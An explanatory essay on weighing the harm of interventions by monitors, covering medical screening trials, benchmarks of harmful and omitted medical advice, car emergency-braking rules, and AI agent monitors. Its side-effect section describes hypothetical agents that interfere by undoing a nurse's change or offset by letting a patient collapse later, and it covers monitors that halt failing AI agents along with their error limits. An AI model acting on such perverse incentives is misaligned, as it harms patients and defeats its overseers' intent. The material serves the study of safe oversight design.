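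The trial doesn't show that waiting is safe for other cancers. Surveillance also brings the anxiety and repeated tests that Piessens and colleagues described, and each test can start its own cascade. A designer who adds "wait and recheck" to a monitor's options should therefore give it a penalty above zero.

### Alarm budgets and guarantees

A designer can limit the number of false alarms instead of assigning each one a penalty. If staff can handle about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 people, the monitor needs a specificity of 99%. Limits like this are easy to understand and check. Limiting all alarms, including correct ones, is more dangerous because it would suppress alarms for real cases during an outbreak. A limit on false alarms can also be much too high, as in the robot study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, which allowed 5% false alarms.

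Two papers from 2026 add statistical guarantees. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stops AI agents that seem likely to fail. It keeps a running total of evidence, starting at 1, and at each step checks seven rules that look for signs such as repeated failed actions. In their experiment, the total grew by about 6.5% when at least one rule matched and shrank by about 23% when none did. The monitor stopped the agent if the total reached 100 at step 50 or later. An agent that matched a rule at every step would reach 100 at step 73, and each step without a match would cancel the growth from about four steps with a match.

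Chen and colleagues proved limits on both kinds of error: stopping runs that would have succeeded and missing runs that would have failed. The limits hold if new runs resemble the ones used for training and if small changes to the training data wouldn't change the monitor's behavior much. The first assumption could fail with a new model or a different kind of task.

In a test on 120 software bugs with a small open model, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens, but the agent fixed 19 bugs instead of 22. That could be worthwhile if the saved tokens were used to work on other bugs, but not if the three lost fixes were the ones that mattered.

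The false alarm rate was 13.6%, although the researchers had set the method's error parameter to 1%. That parameter covers only part of the risk. The full limit also allows for successful runs that look like failures, and the researchers had tolerated up to 10% of these in training. The test included only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

One wrongly stopped run shows how hard such cases are. The agent had to fix the default permissions for uploaded files. It made the change at step 19 and was searching the documentation when the monitor stopped it at step 73. The monitor's evidence about it had grown in exactly the same way as its evidence about another agent that kept trying to edit text it couldn't find.

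The guarantee also doesn't cover whether stopping the agent or handing its task to a stronger model would help. Chen and colleagues say this depends on the application. Their monitor predicts only whether the agent will fail, as does the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested.

The safety check used by Lamaakal and colleagues instead tests whether a model's recent error rate is above a limit, such as 20%. It gets correct labels for a random sample of recent cases, measures the model's error rate on them and adds a margin for uncertainty. If the result is above the limit, the system hands cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining. With 95% confidence, the check will never let the model keep working while its recent error rate is above the limit.

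The guarantee protects against missing a problem but does not limit needless interventions. The margin is large when there are few labels. Under the paper's main formula, even a model that made no mistakes would need more than 170 checked cases to get below a 20% limit. If labels arrive late, the margin stays wide and the system becomes more cautious, as the researchers acknowledge. A shortage of labels could therefore trigger a rollback when nothing is wrong with the model. The main results don't include how often this happened.

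### Penalizing side effects

All these methods need a list of harms to count. AI safety researchers have also tried to discourage harms that nobody thought to list, by penalizing an agent for changing the world more than its task requires:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{change from the baseline}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the change matters. The harder choice is the baseline, meaning what the agent's effects are compared with.

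Suppose an AI agent manages equipment on a hospital ward, and a nurse turns up a patient's oxygen. If the baseline is how the ward looked when the agent started, the nurse's change counts against the agent, which can improve its score by turning the oxygen back down. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, calls this bad incentive "interference".

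An inaction baseline compares the ward with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a nurse turning up the oxygen. But this baseline can create a different problem, called offsetting. If the agent prevents a patient's collapse, the patient's survival counts as a change from the baseline, and the agent can reduce its penalty by letting the patient collapse later.

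Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggested a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the patient is safe, doing nothing leaves the patient safe, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. They measured change by how many states of the world the agent could no longer reach, so the penalty grows with the amount of permanent damage.

The stepwise baseline still depends on what doing nothing means. In a moving car, it might mean letting go of the wheel. A crash would then be part of the baseline, and the agent would receive no penalty for causing one. Staying on the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues noted that such a default is hard to define for every task. An agent controlling a ventilator has the same problem, because doing nothing could kill the patient.

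Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, in 2020. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $N$ is the number of extra goals. The idea is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably also affects things people care about but forgot to mention.

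*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that these methods mostly apply to small environments such as grid worlds, where the agent can observe everything. Krakovna's experiments, for example, computed whether the agent could get from every state to every other state, which is impossible for a hospital or the internet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's method to accept any scoring function in place of the $Q$ values. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during use instead of fixing it in advance, with a guarantee on how often violations occur.

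A penalty on change is also a crude substitute for a penalty on harm. Removing a dangerous tumor changes a great deal, while a false fraud finding may harm someone by changing only one line in a database. When designers know how an intervention can harm people, they should penalize that harm directly.

### Does charging for action cause neglect?

The main objection to this approach is that a system penalized for acting will learn to do nothing. With a stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so it is always the best choice when $\lambda$ is large enough. The guarantees in *Learn then Bet* have a similar weakness. As Chen and colleagues tighten the limit on false interventions, the guarantee that the monitor will catch failures eventually becomes meaningless.

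Net benefit doesn't automatically favor inaction, because it also includes missed cases. Among the 100,000 people, a very strict monitor with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99.99% would raise 100 correct alarms and only about 10 false ones.

| Threshold | Original monitor | Very strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0042 | +0.0010 |
| 10% | −0.0008 | +0.0010 |

The strict monitor misses 400 people, which is neglect only if catching them would have been worth the harm to everyone else. If the right threshold is 1%, it would have been worth it, and the strict monitor's net benefit is less than a quarter of the original's. The strict monitor is the better choice if the right threshold is 10%.

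The objection does hold when the people who decide how much weight to give the harm of acting don't bear the harm of missed cases. An insurer pays for a biopsy now, but a missed cancer may appear years later, when the patient has a different insurer. The first insurer's monitor would probably raise too few alarms, for the same reason that the banks in Takáts's model report too much.

It also holds when nobody checks for missed cases. In UK Biobank, flagging by radiographers missed 16 serious conditions, which were found only because a radiologist also read every scan.

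Designers can accidentally make a monitor intervene too rarely if they count the same harm several times. If acting on a real problem does 99 times as much good as acting on a false alarm does harm, the monitor should act when the probability of a problem is above 1%. A designer who includes the harm in this threshold, then adds a penalty for each alarm and another for side effects, might count it three times, which would raise the threshold to 2.9%.

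Each action should have its own threshold, so having gentler responses available makes neglect less likely. Suppose catching a real problem early does 10 units of good. An operation that does 1 unit of harm to a healthy person is worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem is above 9.1%. If a phone call catches the problem just as well and does only 0.01 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Counting these harms would prevent many unnecessary operations but very few phone calls.

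## Testing a monitor together with the actions it triggers

Even a designer who gives sensible weight to the harm of intervening may not know how much harm a monitor causes. Measuring that requires testing the monitor together with the actions people take after an alarm, and many evaluations stop well before that.

### Five levels of evaluation

The easiest way to evaluate a monitor is to run it on old records and check how well its scores separate people who had the problem from people who didn't. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study that ran commercial software on 30,724 scans from Norway's breast screening program. The software had an AUC of 0.93. If radiologists had read only the scans it rated as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found.

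This is promising, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before. If 30% of the scans contain 97% of the cancers, cancer is more than three times as common in those scans as in the full set. Knowing this could lead radiologists to recall more women, and old records can't show whether it would.

The level above stored data is workload, the number of alarms each responder has to handle. The next levels are the actions people take, the complications of those actions, and finally outcomes such as death and disability for everyone the monitor watched. Higher levels usually take more time and more people to measure, but a monitor can improve on one level and get worse on the next.

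Suppose a hospital updates a monitor that watches 100,000 people, 500 of whom have the condition. The update raises the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 90% but lowers its specificity from 98% to 97%. Ten nurses answer the alarms. They acted on 90% of the old version's alarms, but the new version produces so many that they act on only 75%. As in earlier examples, early treatment spares one in ten people with the condition from serious harm. Treatment and its follow-up seriously injure 5 in every 1,000 people treated.

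| Level | Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | AUC | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Workload | Alarms per nurse | 239 | 344 |
| Actions | People with the condition treated | 360 | 338 |
| Actions | People without it treated | 1,791 | 2,239 |
| Complications | People seriously injured | 11 | 13 |
| Final outcomes | People seriously harmed by the condition or the treatment | 25 | 29 |

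The new version is better at telling sick people from healthy ones, but more people come to harm. Even if the nurses still acted on 90% of alarms, the total would be 25, the same as before, because the extra injuries would cancel out the benefit of catching more cases.

### Choosing what to compare with

A hospital should compare a monitor with usual practice, because staff notice many problems without it. If nurses would have spotted 300 of the 360 people anyway, only 60 were treated early because of the monitor.

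Comparing a monitor with never acting shows whether the actions do more good than harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues needed this comparison to discover that robot monitors with good detection scores were no better than leaving the robot alone. A hospital can't withhold all treatment from sick patients to make this comparison. In screening, though, usual practice is often to do nothing, and comparing a monitor with usual practice is then the same as comparing it with never acting.

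Comparing a monitor with random alarms at the same rate tests whether it matters which patients get the alarm. Suppose 50 patients die on wards without alarms, 40 die on similar wards with a monitor, and 42 die on similar wards where random alarms send nurses to just as many patients. Most of the benefit then comes from the extra visits, and the hospital could get it by scheduling more rounds. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested on question-answering barely beat random interventions. Random alarms are acceptable when they trigger a bedside check, but not when they trigger a biopsy.

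### Following people who never set off an alarm

A study that follows only the people who set off an alarm can't find the cases that the monitor missed. Studies that wait for missed cases to be discovered later can also overstate the share of cases the monitor catches. If a monitor catches 80 cases and misses 20, its sensitivity is 80%. If the researchers learn of only 10 of the missed cases, they will calculate a sensitivity of 89%.

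A monitor can also harm people who never trigger an alarm. Someone with a normal result may put off seeing a doctor about a lump, and nurses busy with false alarms have less time for other patients. Researchers can detect these harms only by comparing everyone in the monitored group with everyone in a similar unmonitored group, which is also how they estimate overdiagnosis.

### Cancer detection as a substitute endpoint

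A surrogate endpoint is a result researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters, because measuring that outcome would take too long or require too many people. In cancer screening, the outcome that matters most is usually death, and the quickest surrogate is the number of cancers found. That number is a poor surrogate because it rises when screening finds harmless tumors.

The number of late-stage cancers per person is a better measure, because overdiagnosed tumors are mostly early-stage and aren't counted in it, but it can still mislead. Suppose screening finds 20 cancers at stage III that doctors would otherwise have found at stage IV, after they had spread to distant parts of the body. Without screening, 18 of these patients would have died within five years. If half of patients with stage III cancer usually die in that time, we would expect 10 deaths and conclude that screening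 saved eight people. But tumors that were about to spread may be unusually aggressive. If 17 of the 20 patients die anyway, screening saved only one.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

The Galleri blood test detects chemical marks on fragments of DNA. Machine learning software uses the pattern of marks to check for signs of cancer and predict where in the body it began. CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* reports that the NHS-Galleri trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Researchers randomly assigned them to standard cancer screening alone or with a Galleri test each year for three years.

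The main goal was to reduce the combined number of stage III and stage IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer. The trial did not achieve this, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Stage IV diagnoses were 14% lower with Galleri, while diagnoses at stages I to III were 19% higher. These are the totals for all types of cancer:

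| | With Galleri | Standard screening only |
|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 1,173 | 290 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 |

Screening results alone show 883 extra cancers, but 646 fewer were found in other ways, so the difference across all participants is 237. If the groups were equal in size, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Like MASAI, the trial can't yet show how many of the extra cancers are early diagnoses and how many are overdiagnoses.

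Charles Swanton, who co-led the NHS-Galleri trial, acknowledged in its announcement that the trial missed its main goal, but pointed to a reduction of more than 20% on a secondary goal set in advance. CLP reports that stage IV diagnoses fell by 22% in the second round of testing and 26% in the third. One defender of the results told Pulse Today that having fewer patients with metastatic disease greatly increases the number doctors could cure.

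Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research disagreed. He told Pulse Today that when a trial misses its main goal, favorable secondary results are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit". He also questioned whether a shift in stage is the right thing to measure.

Houlston is right about proof, because researchers choose a main goal in advance so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterward. Setting the secondary goal in advance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

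The later rounds are also hard to interpret on their own. The first blood test finds some cancers that are already advanced, so any benefit should appear mainly in later rounds, as it did. But if the first test finds stage IV cancers that would have caused symptoms a year later, stage IV diagnoses will fall in the second year even if nobody benefits. This problem affects the overall reduction of 14% less, and that reduction is better evidence than a rise in cancers found. It suggests that Galleri moved some diagnoses from stage IV to stage III or earlier, but it doesn't show whether those patients will live longer. The researchers will keep following participants to compare deaths.

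### What AI mammography trials still have to show

*Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025) lists the aims of using AI to read mammograms as finding more cancers, recalling fewer women and improving workflow. Software could achieve all three aims without preventing any deaths.

Yao and Chae point out that decades of trial data support mammography as a way to reduce breast cancer deaths. AI that finds more cancers may not reduce deaths further, because the extra cancers are ones that radiologists would have missed, and these could be more or less dangerous than average. MASAI stayed within its limit on interval cancers, but trials still need to show that finding the extra cancers leads to fewer advanced cancers in later rounds and eventually fewer deaths.

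### Benchmarks that count both kinds of error

Trials are slow, and developers release new language models every few months. A benchmark can test each model quickly, but it needs to penalize both harmful advice and missing advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and 1,000 variations on them.

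The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each option from 1 to 9. The model should recommend any option rated 7 or higher, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an option rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the action's value is uncertain. The researchers classed an error as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

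Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every system did better than recommending nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

This is good evidence that language models don't always do too much. The triage studies described earlier mostly found the opposite error, but they examined a different question. A chatbot can send too many people to the emergency department and still fail to recommend a blood test that one of them needs.

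Some features of the benchmark make it more likely to find omissions. Software compared each answer with the list of options, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. The doctors rated only medical harm to the patient, so wasted money didn't count. Many wasteful actions ended up in the "uncertain" category, which carries no harm rating, and a safe scan that is likely to lead to a cascade of further care could end up there too.

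The main score also gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of the models, so the weights aren't estimates of how much worse a severe error is for patients.

The researchers also ran a randomized experiment in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for some cases with AI and some without. The doctors did better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations it gave them, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had included every useful suggestion from the AI, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's. Testing the AI alone would not have shown that doctors often left out its good advice. But no patients received these plans, so even this experiment could not measure complications or final outcomes.

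*IatroBench* (2026), a later related benchmark, scores the harm from omissions in 60 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios but 4 on one about reducing the harm from a risky activity, where Claude Opus scored 1. A single average for omissions would hide these differences between scenarios, so developers should report results by type of case.

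*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the doctors with a panel of language models, which makes it much cheaper to evaluate new answers. It also counts economic harm, which NOHARM leaves out. However, models on the panel could share a blind spot with the model they are judging. Having doctors check a random sample of the verdicts would help reveal that.

### A car safety rule that tests for needless braking

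Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. A false alarm can cause a crash, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The US standard for these systems, FMVSS 127, tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

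Most of the standard is about missed dangers. Cars must avoid hitting a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in a range of situations, including pedestrian tests in the dark. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* also sets two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives over a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover roadworks.
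- The car drives between two parked vehicles that are 4.5 meters apart.

Each test takes place with and without the driver braking. The system passes if the braking it adds is less than 0.25 g, a deceleration of about 9 km/h per second. A car that braked hard for everything would fail the standard even if it avoided every collision.

But the two tests provide little evidence of how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. Each run starts about 110 meters from the plate or the parked vehicles, so one run of each version covers less than half a kilometer. To be 95% confident that a car brakes needlessly less than once every 100,000 km, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 km of driving without a false activation. The tests are more informative than the same distance of ordinary driving because they use situations that could fool a sensor, but they cover only two such situations.

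NHTSA (2024) called the tests a "minimum level of assurance". It had also considered requiring cars to record any automatic braking that cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Several safety groups supported this, but Volkswagen objected that judging whether braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most cars can't store. NHTSA dropped the idea, so the standard doesn't provide a routine count of false activations on real roads.

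Carmakers also warned that the tests for missed dangers would cause needless braking. In the hardest test, the car follows another vehicle at 80 km/h with a gap of only 12 meters, or about half a second. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian said that to pass, a car would have to brake earlier, when it is less certain that a crash is coming. CUSUM involves the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. NHTSA replied that needless braking is a defect if it creates an unreasonable safety risk, and that manufacturers are responsible for fixing it. One of the six vehicles NHTSA tested passed the hardest test in all five attempts, but this doesn't show whether a car can pass without braking needlessly more often.

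The standard is due to take effect for most manufacturers on September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this to September 1, 2031, saying that current systems still struggle at high speeds and in low light (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is not final, and NHTSA is asking the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which the two track tests can't supply.

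The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at risk, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The car industry has been challenging the whole standard in court since January 2025, but the case is on hold, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

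### What a deployer should publish

A hospital, school district or company that uses a monitor should publish at least the following figures. Each would have exposed a problem described earlier.

| Figure | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Base rate, sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold in use | Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another |
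| Alarms per responder per shift, and the share that needed action | Intensive care monitors in San Francisco made 187 audible alarms per bed per day |
| Share of alarms that staff act on, and how quickly | Nurses in Philadelphia responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action |
| Extra tests, treatments and complications compared with similar people who were not monitored | Needless ECGs before cataract surgery led to an estimated 5 to 11 extra events per 100 patients |
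| Problems found later in people who set off no alarm | The original Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of sepsis cases in an outside test |
| Extra diagnoses that a later fall in cases doesn't balance out | About 100 of the 149 tumors found by German neuroblastoma screening were probably overdiagnosed |
| Share of decisions reversed on review, and how long that took | Michigan's automatic fraud findings were wrong in 93% of the cases reviewed |
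| False alarm rate after each update, using independently checked cases | In simulations, retraining on contaminated labels raised the false alarm rate while the AUC stayed stable |
| Final outcomes for everyone monitored, compared with usual practice | Software that interpreted fetal heart recordings did not improve outcomes for babies |

Deployers can get the number of alarms and the response times from their own logs within weeks. Counting missed cases requires follow-up, and measuring extra treatment and final outcomes also requires a comparison group. A single school or small hospital will rarely have enough cases to measure these reliably, so the vendor should combine results from many sites and publish both the combined and the site-level results. If nobody has measured a figure, the deployer should write "unknown" instead of leaving it out.
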